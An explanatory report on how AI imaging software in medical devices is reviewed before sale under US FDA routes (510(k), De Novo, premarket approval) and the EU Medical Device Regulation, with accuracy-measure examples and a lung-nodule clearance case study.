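# Regulating AI in Medical Imaging Devices: Requirements Before Sale and the Evidence Behind Them

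## What is AI imaging software, and who decides whether it may be sold?

AI imaging software uses machine learning to produce, improve or interpret medical images such as X-rays, ultrasound, MRI and computed tomography (CT) scans. A machine-learning program derives its behaviour from examples, often many thousands of past scans, whereas older software followed rules that a programmer wrote. These products may clean up a grainy image, outline a suspected tumour or alert a hospital to a scan in the queue that looks urgent.

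Most countries regulate AI imaging software as a medical device, the same legal category as scanners and hip implants. Before selling it, a company must usually satisfy an outside reviewer. In the United States, this is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a federal agency. In the European Union, it is usually a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to examine devices. Both normally judge evidence that the manufacturer gathers and submits, rather than testing the software themselves.

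### One chest CT, from scanner to report

Suppose a patient arrives at an emergency department short of breath, and the doctor orders a chest CT scan. The scanner sends X-rays through the body from many angles, and a computer turns the measurements into cross-sectional images. Machine learning can be used even before the first X-ray. AuntMinnie's *GE HealthCare again tops FDA AI device list* mentions an AI function from the scanner maker GE HealthCare that automatically positions the patient in the scanner.

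The next step is reconstruction, the computation that turns raw measurements into images. A lower radiation dose gives a grainier picture, and a neural network can learn to reduce the grain. Deep learning, which is machine learning with large neural networks, is now standard at this step in both MRI and CT, according to the review *AI in radiology and interventions*. Reconstruction software does not assess disease, but every later step depends on the images it produces. If the network smooths away a faint nodule, neither the radiologist nor any later program will find it.

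The finished scan then joins a reading queue. Triage software (CADt) checks it for an urgent condition, such as a blood clot in the arteries of the lung, and alerts the radiologist if it finds signs of one. The radiologist still reads every scan, so the software changes the order in which scans are read. If the software misses a clot, the scan keeps its ordinary place in the queue, and the wait may harm the patient when the queue is long.

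Once the radiologist opens the scan, detection software (CADe) can mark spots that may be lung nodules. Diagnosis software (CADx) characterises a finding, for instance by scoring how likely a nodule is to be cancer, and some products do both jobs. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the FDA refuses to treat these types as interchangeable because their tests differ. In testing, a detection program has to find the abnormality, while a diagnosis program may only have to score a finding that the user has already pointed out.

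Measurement software produces a number, such as the volume of a nodule, which the radiologist can compare with last year's. Some of this software replaces an invasive procedure. For example, Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiology Roundup of FDA News* (2026) includes newly cleared software that estimates fractional flow reserve from a CT scan of the heart. Fractional flow reserve is the ratio of blood pressure beyond a narrowing in a coronary artery to the pressure before it, which cardiologists otherwise measure by threading a wire into the artery.

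The last step is the written report. Language models can draft one, but regulators have not settled how to review products that do this. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking for comments on generative AI in devices. A month later, *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) reported that the agency had not yet authorised any device that uses generative AI.

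Studies disagree on how common each function is. *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States* (Rowe, Stubbs and Rowe, 2026) classified 57.5% of the FDA's listings, across all specialties, as interpretation of images and signals, 28.0% as decision support (including triage) and only 5.7% as measurement. *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* (Singh, Bapna and colleagues, 2025) found that quantitative image analysis was the most common use. The results probably differ because the definitions do, since Rowe and colleagues counted software that outlines organs as interpretation.

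### Built into the scanner or sold separately

Some of this software is built into the scanner. In *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Alshahrani (2026) found that 399 of the 1,614 entries on the FDA's list fall under codes for imaging equipment, including 103 for CT. The AI in these machines typically handles reconstruction, noise reduction, positioning, measurement or the choice of scan settings. Seven large manufacturers account for 288 of the 399 entries.

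Other products run on a hospital's own computers or in the cloud and process images from another company's scanners. Most triage and detection software works this way, but some functions, such as noise reduction, can either come with the scanner or be bought later from another company. In June 2026, for example, the company Subtle Medical obtained clearance for a program that reduces noise in CT images (Imaging Technology News, *Subtle Medical Gets FDA Clearance for CT Image Enhancement Software*, 2026).

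A scanner maker can tune its built-in network to one machine, whereas a vendor of separate software has to handle images from many. Buyers also choose separate software by name, while built-in AI comes as one feature among dozens. Alshahrani suggests that radiologists may be less aware of built-in AI, though nobody seems to have studied this directly. Legally, a software function is classified by its purpose, whether it is built into a scanner or sold separately.

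### Intended use and risk class

A device's intended use is the manufacturer's statement of what the device is for, which patients it is for, and who should use it. This can determine whether a program is a medical device. A program that counts bright spots in photographs of the night sky is not one, but nearly the same program would be if it were sold to find nodules in lungs.

The MDCG (2025), a group of member-state representatives that advises on EU device law, defines medical device software as software intended to fulfil a medical purpose, alone or in combination. Whether software is a device, and which risk class it falls into, depend almost entirely on what the maker claims for it rather than how it works, according to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026), a consultancy's explainer. rapath's *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)*, an informal guide, classifies an algorithm that finds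 nodules on scans as a device, but not an archive that only stores and retrieves those scans.

Under the US federal rule, eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), a device's intended use is the objective intent of those responsible for its labelling. Evidence of that intent can come from outside the label, including advertising, spoken statements, the design of the product and the circumstances of its sale. A company therefore cannot disclaim diagnosis in the manual while its sales staff promise it. But if doctors use an authorised device for something else, the company's knowledge of this does not by itself make the other use an intended one. When the FDA reviews a device before sale, it typically relies on the application itself, above all the draft labelling, as FDA Law Blog's *Proposed Changes to the Device Intended Use Regulation* (2017) explained.

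The wording also determines what the manufacturer has to prove. If the statement reads "adults having chest CT with contrast dye", the evidence must cover those patients, and a hospital that runs the software on a child is using it outside the group it was tested on.

In the United States, Congress has excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets that exclusion. To qualify, a program must meet four criteria, the first of which is that its maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image. Triage, detection, diagnosis and noise-reduction software all fail this criterion, as the researcher Bill Lotter told Carey in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*. But a program that turns a radiologist's written findings into a proposed summary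 works from text. According to Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, the FDA now leaves such a program under "enforcement discretion", which means that the agency does not actively regulate it. A program that produced the same summary by analysing the image would still need authorisation.

If software counts as a device, its risk class determines how much scrutiny it gets. The more harm a device could do if it failed, the more its maker must show, and the less the law leaves to the maker's own judgement. The United States has three classes. Most class I devices go on sale without an application to the FDA. Class II devices carry moderate risk and usually need clearance, while class III devices carry the highest risk and face the most demanding review.

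Most AI devices fall into the middle risk classes. Of the 1,357 FDA listings that Rowe and colleagues examined, 1,341 were class II, 16 were class III and none was class I. Class I is empty partly because a product that needs no application has no authorisation document to list. Of the 125 entries on Australia's list, by contrast, 25 were low-risk, 99 were in two moderate-risk classes and one was high-risk. Each country defines its own risk classes in law, so the same label may not mean the same scrutiny in another country.

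### Who is responsible for what

The manufacturer has most of the duties. It writes the intended use, builds and tests the software, applies for authorisation and runs a quality system (documented procedures for design, testing and complaints). According to Alshahrani, US quality rules apply to manufacturers of every size and have followed the international standard ISO 13485 since February 2026. In Europe the manufacturer also needs clinical evidence for its medical claims, and Simmons & Simmons' *Software under the medical devices regulations* notes that this includes claims in advertising.

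The regulator sets the requirements, decides on applications where the law gives it that task, and can act against unsafe products after sale. How much it should leave to manufacturers is disputed. The software company Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to exempt several types of radiology AI from clearance under certain conditions, and the agency refused in April 2026. Carey reports that the FDA drew on its own records in its reply. For one type of computer-aided product, it had put every clearance application over several years on hold, each time partly because of flaws in the performance tests or their results. Many of those applicants had already taken a similar product through review. The FDA is a party to the dispute, but its records are evidence against assuming that one clearance proves a company competent to judge its next product alone.

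In Europe, a notified body does much of what the FDA's reviewers do in America. It examines the manufacturer's documents and quality system and, if satisfied, issues the certificate the manufacturer needs to put the CE mark on the product. Manufacturers choose and pay their notified body, and national authorities designate and supervise it, so it is not a government agency in the ordinary sense.

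The hospital decides whether to buy the software and where to use it. It has to check that the product works with its scanners and train its staff. It must also keep to the intended use or take responsibility for departing from it. In the United States, it must report deaths that a device may have caused. Its radiologists still make the final check on much of this software's output. *Role of AI in clinical decision-making* (2025), an analysis of FDA-authorised devices that mostly use imaging data, classed 52% as assistive, meaning a user has to confirm what the device proposes. The rest supplied information or decisions more independently.

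### How to score the software

To measure how accurate a product is, each of these parties needs a reference standard, the best available determination of whether each patient has the condition. For a clot in the lung, it might be the agreed reading of several experienced radiologists. For cancer, it is often a biopsy. Carey recounts the FDA's observation that, in breast screening, a physician often cannot tell a correct alarm from a false one until the patient has had a biopsy.

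The table gives invented results for triage software on 1,000 chest scans.

| | Clot present (reference standard) | No clot (reference standard) | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Software flags the scan | 45 | 76 | 121 |
| Software does not flag it | 5 | 874 | 879 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the software flags, here 45 of 50, or 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it leaves unflagged, here 874 of 950, or 92%. Even at these rates, only 45 of the 121 alarms are correct, about 37%, because healthy patients far outnumber those with a clot. If only 10 patients in 1,000 had a clot, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 9 correct alarms and about 79 false ones.

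Errors in the reference standard distort all of this. If the radiologists miss a small clot that the software caught, the table records its correct alarm as a false one.

Most such software first computes a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more clots but causes more false alarms. The ROC curve shows this trade-off by plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (one minus specificity) at every possible threshold. The AUC is the area under this curve, and it equals the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. If three diseased cases score 90, 70 and 40 and two healthy ones score 60 and 30, the diseased case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Scoring at random would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. The AUC is convenient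 for comparing algorithms, but a hospital works at particular thresholds, where two products with the same AUC can miss very different numbers of clots.

### How many devices there are

The FDA last updated its list of AI-enabled medical devices on 4 September 2026. Alshahrani copied the list the following month and counted 1,614 entries, covering decisions from September 1995 to June 2026. Radiology accounts for 1,230 of them, or 76%, and cardiovascular medicine, the next largest category, for 154. The agency authorised 18 of the listed devices in 2016 and 335 in 2025.

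Each entry is an authorisation, so a product can have several entries if new versions are listed separately. The triage company Aidoc, for example, has 35 entries under six product names. After merging such repeats, Alshahrani counted 1,195 distinct devices, 878 of them in radiology.

Smaller totals in recent papers mostly reflect older versions of the list. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, counted 1,357 devices up to 5 December 2025, with 1,059 in radiology. Rowe and colleagues took the same total from the list a month later but put radiology at 1,038, so the count by specialty is slightly uncertain. Some authorisations are also added to the list late. The September 2026 version has 1,433 entries with decisions up to the end of 2025, so at least 76 of those authorisations were missing in January.

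The list is also incomplete. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* page explains that staff identify devices mainly by AI-related terms in the public summaries of authorisation decisions or in a device's classification. They can therefore miss a scanner whose summary describes its reconstruction method without using such terms. *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* points out the same weakness, and could determine the type of imaging for only 629 of 1,094 radiology devices from the fields available. American hospitals can therefore probably buy more AI imaging devices legally than the list suggests, and the list does not record how many of them hospitals use.

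## How does the United States review this software before sale?

Each authorisation on the FDA's list came by one of three routes: 510(k) clearance, De Novo classification or premarket approval (PMA). Nearly all came by 510(k). Of the 691 AI devices authorised between 1995 and July 2023, 668 had 510(k) clearance, 20 had gone through De Novo and 3 through PMA, according to Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*. The split barely changed with another year of data. Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu (2025), in *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, counted 950 devices, of which 924 came by 510(k), 22 by De Novo and 4 by PMA. The 510(k) share is similar for medical devices in general. Shapiro, in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, a law-journal article that defends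 the system, puts it at about 98% of all devices that need review before sale.

By default, US law places any device that came to market after 28 May 1976, the date of the Medical Device Amendments, in class III, which requires premarket approval. A manufacturer can avoid premarket approval through the 510(k) route by showing that its product is substantially equivalent to a legally marketed device in a lower class. If no such device exists, the manufacturer can use the De Novo route to ask the FDA to place the new kind of product in class I or II.

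### Statute, regulation and guidance

The texts that govern these routes differ in legal force. Congress wrote the statute, which binds both the FDA and the companies it regulates. The central provision, the U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use*, defines the three risk classes and sets out the De Novo procedure and a test for substantial equivalence that the FDA has no power to relax.

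The FDA writes regulations under powers that Congress gave it, and these regulations also bind manufacturers. They appear in Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR). Part 892 covers radiology, and a numbered section such as 892.2060 describes one type of device and lists its risk class and special controls. A product must address the special controls for its type to qualify for class II.

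FDA guidance explains how the agency currently thinks a manufacturer can satisfy the statute and the regulations, but it binds neither the agency nor manufacturers. *The 510(k) Program* (2014), the FDA's guide to substantial equivalence, states this in a notice. A company may take a different approach that meets the law, though it then has to persuade reviewers who are used to the recommended one.

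For diagnosis software (CADx), for example, a regulation requires proof that radiologists read better with the software. Advice on how to design such a test comes from guidance. One example is the FDA's document on detection software, which the agency updated in January 2020, according to *FDA Classifies Three Radiology Devices Into Class II* (Mezher, 2020). The FDA's 2025 guidance on the lifecycle of AI devices has even less authority because it is a draft.

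### 510(k): clearance by comparison

A company can use this route if it can compare its product with a predicate that does not need premarket approval. It must apply at least 90 days before selling the product, unless that type of device is exempt. In the application, the company describes the product, supplies the proposed labelling and compares the product with a named predicate, adding test data where the differences require them.

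The predicate may be a device that the FDA has cleared, admitted through De Novo, or moved down from class III, or one that was on sale before the 1976 law. A device cannot be a predicate if the FDA has taken it off the market or a court has found it misbranded or adulterated. A manufacturer's decision to stop selling a device does not disqualify it.

To clear the new product, the FDA must find that it has the same intended use as the predicate. It must also find that one of these statements is true:

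- The product has the same technological characteristics as the predicate.
- The characteristics differ, but the evidence shows that the product is "as safe and effective as a legally marketed device", and the product "does not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness".

In this legal sense, technological characteristics differ when there is a significant change in materials, design, energy source or other features.

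The allowance for new technology lets AI products use older software as a predicate. Suppose the predicate measures lung nodules with hand-written rules and the new product measures them with a neural network. That is probably a significant change in design, but the main question for both products is how accurate the measurements are, so the FDA can compare them on the same tests. If the new product also removed scans it scored as normal from the radiologist's queue, it would raise the question of what happens to patients whose scans no radiologist reads. The predicate did not raise that question, so 510(k) would not be available. The change would probably also alter the intended use.

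Under the FDA's 2014 guidance, two products can have the "same intended use" even if they are for different diseases or groups of patients. Such a difference creates a new intended use only when it may affect safety or effectiveness in a way that a comparison with the predicate cannot settle.

The comparison also limits how much evidence the agency seeks. The agency relies in part on its earlier judgement that the predicate was reasonably safe and effective, and concentrates on what has changed. When the technology differs, Congress allows the agency to request only the minimum information needed to decide on equivalence, and the agency must consider the least burdensome way for the company to provide it. FDA's *Benefit-Risk Factors to Consider When Determining Substantial Equivalence in Premarket Notifications (510(k))* (2018) covers how to weigh benefits and risks in such cases.

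If the FDA finds the product equivalent, the company may sell it, and the product takes on the predicate's class and controls. If the FDA does not find it equivalent because the test data fell short, the company can apply again with better data. If the product has no valid predicate, has a new intended use or raises different questions, the company must instead seek premarket approval or, if the risk is low enough, a De Novo classification.

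The company must either write a public summary of its application or promise to give the safety and effectiveness information to anyone who asks. The FDA must release any summary within 30 days of its decision. Sivakumar and colleagues found that these documents vary in completeness, which makes it hard to tell whether a test went unreported or was never done.

### De Novo: the first of a kind

When no predicate exists, a company can ask the FDA to classify its product directly. If it proposes class II, it must draft special controls and explain how they would provide reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. The statute gives the FDA 120 days to decide. The FDA may decline the request if it knows of a suitable predicate, if the product's risk is more than moderate, or if it sees no way to write adequate controls.

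A successful request allows the product to be sold and creates a new device type. Later companies can then use the product as a predicate. They don't have to draft controls or argue for a risk class, but they must meet the controls established in the first company's case.

Congress told the FDA to announce each of these classifications in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, within 30 days. The orders that write them into the Code have taken much longer. The Federal Register's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026) took effect on 17 June 2026, more than three years after the classification began to apply on 24 February 2023. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026) reports that the FDA added software that predicts how tissue responds to ablation to the Code on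 30 November 2026, nearly three years after that classification began. The controls apply in the meantime, but a competitor who checks only the Code will not find them.

### Premarket approval

The FDA places a device in Class III when, as far as it can tell from the available information, general and special controls cannot make the device acceptably safe and effective. The device must also support life, be substantially important in preventing harm to health, or present a potential unreasonable risk of illness or injury. The manufacturer must show that the device is safe and effective independently of any earlier product.

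The FDA usually bases a finding of effectiveness on well-controlled investigations, including clinical ones where appropriate. It may accept other valid scientific evidence if qualified experts could fairly conclude from it that the device works as labelled. It weighs the probable benefit to the intended patients against the probable risk. A panel of outside experts may review the application, holding meetings where both the company and the agency can present their case.

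A company can also ask the FDA for a meeting to find out in advance what evidence it will need. The FDA must specify the evidence in writing within 30 days after the meeting and keep to that answer unless doing so could harm public health.

As with the other routes, the FDA publishes decision summaries. Lin and colleagues used them in their review and recorded all 691 devices as class II, including the three with premarket approval. This may be because the FDA later moved those types of device out of class III, as it did with some detection software.

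### The radiology device types

A product's type determines what its manufacturer has to test. Five sections of Part 892 matter most for software that processes or interprets images, and each describes a class II device type. The table summarises the current special controls for these types from eCFR, the government's online copy of the regulations.

| Section | Type | How the type arose | What the special controls call for |
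|---|---|---|---|
| 892.2050 | Image management and processing | Rule of 1998, amended in 2021 | Voluntary standards for image files, compression and test patterns |
| 892.2060 | CADx for suspected cancer | De Novo classification, 2017 | Better reading with the software, plus standalone tests |
| 892.2070 | CADe | Moved down from class III in 2020 | Better reading with the software, plus standalone performance |
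| 892.2080 | CADt | De Novo classification, 2018 | Effective triage, plus standalone tests |
| 892.2090 | Combined detection and diagnosis | De Novo classification, 2018 | Better reading with the software, plus standalone tests, including location accuracy where relevant |

FDA decisions in 2017 and 2018 moved much of computer-aided reading from premarket approval to 510(k) clearance. In July 2017 the agency put AI-based diagnosis software for breast imaging in class II. AuntMinnie's *FDA moves to reclassify CAD software to class II* explains that vendors of similar products could then apply for clearance instead of the more rigorous approval. The agency did the same for triage software on 13 February 2018, at one company's request (FDA, 2020).

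The combined detection and diagnosis type began with OsteoDetect, a program that finds wrist fractures on X-rays. In *FDA Defines Radiological Computer Assisted Detection and Diagnosis Software*, Hyman (2018) noted that the agency's definition was much broader than that product, covering fractures, lesions and other disease-specific findings on several kinds of scan. The FDA did not publish the regulation until June 2025.

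Detection software was handled differently because it was already in class III. The FDA proposed in 2018 to move certain products to a lower class and did so in January 2020. Ridley's *FDA finalizes easier rules for CADe software* lists the covered uses as detecting breast cancer on mammograms, and lung nodules and tooth decay on X-rays. The current regulation also mentions breast lesions on ultrasound.

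For diagnosis software, the manufacturer must submit results that "demonstrate that the device improves reader performance in the intended use population". The rule for detection software has almost the same wording, but adds that the evidence may come from standalone tests, direct comparisons or reader studies, "as applicable". That phrase seems to leave the FDA some room to accept a product without a new reader study.

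The combined type has a further condition on who takes part in the test: "The reader population must be comprised of the intended user population". If a fracture program is meant for emergency doctors, a test with only specialist radiologists would not be enough.

The manufacturer of triage software must show that it "will provide effective triage", for example by shortening the time before a doctor opens an urgent scan. It does not have to show that the software helps anyone read scans better. Under the definition of this device type, the software may not mark a location on the original image or take cases out of the reading queue, and the standard of care remains the default for every scan. A company that wants to add a box around a suspected clot therefore needs to use another device type.

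For all four types of software for computer-aided reading, the test set must contain enough cases from "important cohorts" for the manufacturer to estimate performance, with confidence intervals, for each cohort. The regulations do not define "enough". Their examples of cohorts include patients with other diseases and images acquired in different ways, but not sex, age or ethnicity. For the combined type, however, the labelling should break results down by relevant factors such as patient demographics.

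The image processing type covers enhancing images, outlining organs and taking semi-automated measurements, all of which AI products now do. Unlike the controls for the other types, its special controls, in 892.2050, name only technical standards and require no accuracy test or subgroup analysis. The FDA can still request performance data when it compares the product with its predicate, but the regulation does not specify what those data must show.

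Section 892.2055, which the agency added in June 2026, is much stricter. It covers machine-learning software that produces measurements, and its controls include an independent test set and results for important cohorts. But it applies to products with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which lets a manufacturer make listed changes without a new submission. Similar software without a PCCP could apparently still fall under the lighter controls of 892.2050.

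### One clearance, and where it came from

RevealAI-Lung, a CADx program from the Seattle company RevealDx, is an example of this comparison in practice. The FDA (2026) cleared it on 30 January 2026, on an application dated June 2025. When a radiologist finds a nodule on a chest CT and selects it, the program returns a score from 0 to 1. The score reflects how closely the nodule resembles benign and malignant ones in a database of past cases. It is not a percentage risk of cancer.

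The program is intended only for radiologists assessing nodules 6 to 15 mm across in adults, when the nodule was found incidentally, on a scan done for another reason. It is not intended for lung cancer screening, but the database behind its score comes from a screening trial. The requirement to test the program in its intended population therefore matters, because those patients differ from the ones whose data it uses to derive scores.

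The predicate was Optellum's software, which also scores nodules that a user has picked out. RevealDx listed several differences:

- Optellum's product also displays scans, tracks patients and records decisions about their care, while RevealAI-Lung only analyses the nodule.
- Lung specialists may use Optellum's product, but only radiologists may use RevealAI-Lung.
- RevealDx had tested its program on scans with contrast dye and on pure ground-glass nodules, which look like hazy patches rather than solid lumps.

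RevealDx argued that none of this raised new types of questions about safety or effectiveness. Both products had to meet the controls for CADx, and both companies used reader studies to measure how their software affected radiologists' performance. Optellum used the past records of 300 patients, according to *Optellum Virtual Nodule Clinic, Optellum software, Optellum platform*, a page in the consultancy Innolitics' database of FDA decisions. The FDA accepted the comparison and found RevealAI-Lung substantially equivalent.

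The FDA had also cleared Optellum's software through the 510(k) process, in March 2021, under the same section of the regulations. The FDA created that device type in July 2017 through a De Novo decision on breast-imaging software. Software that scores lung nodules on CT can fall into the same class II device type because the regulation describes the purpose broadly, as characterising lesions suspicious for cancer.

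Another lung program shows what a numerical target can look like. A week after RevealAI-Lung, the FDA (2026) cleared eyonis LCS, from the French company Median Technologies, as combined detection and diagnosis software. Innolitics' *Median LCS (internal name) / eyonis LCS (trade name) (1.0)* lists these standalone results:

| Measure | Target | Result (confidence interval) |
|---|---:|---:|
| AUC | above 0.800 | 0.904 (0.881 to 0.926) |
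| Sensitivity | above 70% | 84.5% (80.2 to 88.2) |
| Specificity | above 70% | 80.3% (77.3 to 83.0) |

The program comfortably beat every target. The regulation sets no minimum scores, so these targets come from each product's test plan. A program that missed a quarter of the cancers would also have met the sensitivity target. Whether that is good enough depends on how radiologists perform with the software, which is why the rule requires more than standalone results.

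### Do gaps in evidence pass down the chain?

Lin and colleagues criticise the 510(k) route for not requiring independent clinical evidence for every new device. A product may rely on comparison with an earlier device, called a predicate, that had little testing, and small added risks could build up over several generations of devices. They also cite a finding that a third of AI devices cleared this way descend from devices without AI, so the original evidence for those products concerned a different technology.

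Performance could slip over a chain of products. Suppose the first product detects 90% of cancers, and the FDA treats a loss of up to two percentage points as equivalent. If each new product uses the most recent one as its predicate and loses the full two points, the fifth successor detects only 80%. Each comparison shows a loss of only two points, and nobody compares the last product with the first.

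Shapiro argues that substantial equivalence is the right approach for most devices, and describes it as requiring a new device to be at least as safe and effective as its predicate, the earlier device it is compared with. Applied strictly, this requirement would prevent devices from getting gradually worse over successive comparisons. But test results are always somewhat uncertain, so a slightly worse device can pass as equal.

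Special controls are a better answer to the critics. They apply to each new product, no matter how many predicates came before it, and the FDA confirms in its 2014 guidance that a 510(k) must address them. For CADx, the manufacturer must show that radiologists do better with the software than without it. That comparison does not involve the predicate, so a long chain of predicates cannot lower the minimum standard it sets. The standard may be low, since the regulation does not specify how large the improvement must be, and products could still get worse over time while meeting it.

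This defence does not apply to the image-processing software in 892.2050, which has no such performance controls. The exception is large, since Sivakumar and colleagues found that a code for image management and processing was the most common product code in both periods they examined, 2016 to 2020 and 2021 to 2024. They also found clinical testing in the public documents of only 208 of 717 radiology devices, or 29%. Some of the others may have had tests that their summaries left out, and a simple viewing tool may not need a clinical study. But for software that measures a tumour or alters the image a radiologist reads, the strength of the evidence depends largely on what the FDA asked for when it compared the product with its predicate.

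## What does European law require before sale?

The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) has governed the sale of lung-scan software in the European Union since May 2021. Once a notified body has certified the product, the company may sell it in every member state. A second law, the AI Act, will add duties for most AI devices in August 2028 unless the EU amends it first. The European Commission has proposed such an amendment, which the European Parliament and the Council of the EU are still considering.

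Under the MDR, every device has to meet the general safety and performance requirements in the regulation's first annex, whether or not something similar is already on sale. Comparison with an older product is not the main route to market, as it is under the 510(k) process. How closely an outsider checks a device depends on its risk class. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) describes the four classes as low (class I), low to medium (IIa), medium to high (IIb) and high (III) risk. For most class I devices, the manufacturer alone declares that the product complies. From class IIa upwards, the manufacturer needs a notified body.

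Take an imagined product that marks possible nodules on chest CT scans of adults, for radiologists who also read each scan themselves.

### Which class the detector falls into

Rule 11, in Annex VIII of the MDR, classifies software whose output is used to make decisions about diagnosis or treatment by the harm those decisions could cause. This software is in class IIa by default, in class IIb if a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors bodily processes is in class IIa, or in class IIb if a change in a vital sign could mean immediate danger. All other software is in class I.

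Diagnostic software almost always meets the first test, because the rule puts any program that contributes to a diagnosis in class IIa or higher, however mild the condition. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, lists the few purposes that still justify class I, such as recommending workouts to prevent disease or making a prognosis that nobody uses for decisions. None of them covers software that looks for disease on scans. The law firm Osborne Clarke notes that the EU's evaluation found "unnecessary up-classification" in some cases, particularly where software contributes only indirectly to a clinical decision.

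The detector's exact class is less clear. A missed nodule can delay treatment for lung cancer, which can be fatal, so a strict reader of Rule 11 could put the detector in class III. The MDCG's guidance is less strict. It uses a grid from an international forum of regulators, which combines the seriousness of the patient's condition with the weight that the software's output carries. In a critical condition, software that diagnoses or treats is in class III, software that "drives" clinical management is in class IIb, and software that "informs" it is in class IIa. A detector whose marks a radiologist checks probably "drives" clinical management, which would put it in class IIb.

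The manufacturer proposes the class and justifies it from the device's intended use ("intended purpose" in the MDR). If the notified body disagrees and the two cannot resolve it, a national authority decides. In practice, almost no software is in class III, the highest class. COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026), a position paper from the trade association for makers of imaging equipment, found only three class III software products in Eudamed, the EU's device database, all of which program implanted nerve stimulators.

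Software that controls or influences a piece of hardware belongs to the same class as that hardware, unless another rule puts it in a higher one. A CT scanner is in class IIb because it emits ionising radiation for diagnosis, so a reconstruction network built into the scanner is normally in class IIb too.

### From quality system to CE mark

The company first needs a quality system that covers design, suppliers, risk management, clinical evaluation, complaints and follow-up after sale. Most companies build theirs on ISO 13485, the standard that US rules now also follow. Each company must also have a qualified person responsible for regulatory compliance, although small companies may use an outside specialist. For a neural network, a sound system would record which scans went into training, who labelled them and which version passed which test. The MDR does not explicitly require records of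 training data, which matters for the comparison with the AI Act.

Next comes the technical documentation, the file in which the company argues that its product is safe and works. Annex II of the MDR sets out the contents:

- a description of the device, its intended purpose, its users and its variants
- the labels and instructions for use
- information on design and manufacture
- a demonstration, point by point, that the product meets the general requirements
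- the analysis of benefits and risks
- the results of verification and validation, including software tests and the clinical evaluation

For the nodule detector, the risk analysis would cover at least two kinds of error. The program may fail to mark a nodule, and a radiologist who trusts it may look less carefully. It may also mark a harmless blood vessel, which may lead to a needless follow-up scan. The company has to reduce such risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, and it should change the design before relying on warnings.

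The notified body then audits the quality system and reads technical documentation, though not always for every product. For class III devices, it assesses every product's file. For class IIa, it may assess one representative device from each broad category, and for class IIb, one from each narrower group of similar devices. A start-up with a single product will therefore have that product's file examined. A large company with a dozen similar detectors may get its certificate after the notified body has read one file, and the notified body reviews further samples in later years.

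By December 2025, member states had designated 51 notified bodies under the MDR, the European Commission reports. Most are private, for-profit companies. There were far fewer when the regulation took effect, and the shortage delayed certification.

If the assessment succeeds, the notified body issues a certificate that lasts at most five years. The manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity, registers the product and adds the CE mark with the notified body's four-digit number. The notified body then audits the manufacturer regularly, and the manufacturer must keep collecting evidence after sale.

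Some software on sale in Europe has not been through this process. Under the directives that preceded the MDR, manufacturers could put much diagnostic software in class I and certify it themselves. EU lawmakers extended the transition to the MDR twice because they feared shortages. Depending on their class, older devices may stay on the market until the end of 2027 or 2028 if they meet certain conditions, including that the manufacturer makes no significant change to their design or intended purpose. Hospitals should therefore ask whether an imaging program got its CE mark under the MDR or the older directives.

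Hospitals that build software for their own patients do not need the certificate if they meet the general requirements, work under a suitable quality system and justify why no product on the market would serve those patients equally well. They may not sell the software or, at present, pass it to another hospital. In its *Proposal for a Revision of the Medical Device Regulation* (2026), the European Association of Nuclear Medicine (EANM) asks lawmakers to reduce the burden on this kind of development. EANM's members use this software for tasks such as predicting radiation doses.

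### What "sufficient clinical evidence" means

The MDR defines clinical evidence as data, and an evaluation of them, sufficient in amount and quality for a qualified person to judge whether the device is safe and brings the intended clinical benefit. Article 61 requires the manufacturer to specify how much evidence its product needs and to justify that level in light of the product's characteristics and purpose. The notified body then decides whether to accept the justification. The regulation sets no minimum number of patients, required sensitivity or preferred study design.

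The clinical evaluation itself follows a fixed order. The manufacturer writes a plan, collects the existing data, judges their quality, looks for gaps, fills them with new studies where necessary and draws a conclusion about benefit and risk. For software, guidance that the MDCG issued in 2020 divides the question into three parts:

- *Valid clinical association* means that the output relates to a real condition. For the detector, published research on nodules and lung cancer would probably be enough.
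- *Technical performance* means that the program reliably turns its input into the right output, for instance that its marks fall on nodules across different scanners.
- *Clinical performance* means that the output is useful for the intended patients and users. Sensitivity and specificity in adults who have chest CT would count here.

None of this requires the maker of a class IIb detector to run a trial in which patients' care depends on the software, and the maker may be able to rely on stored scans. The manufacturer of a class III device must generally carry out a clinical investigation, a formal study of the device in people. COCIR considers that requirement ill-suited to diagnostic software, for which robust retrospective evidence "may be scientifically stronger and ethically preferable". This argument is reasonable for measuring accuracy, since a retrospective test can include many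 more cancers than a trial of ordinary patients. But stored scans cannot show how the program changes radiologists' decisions in a busy department.

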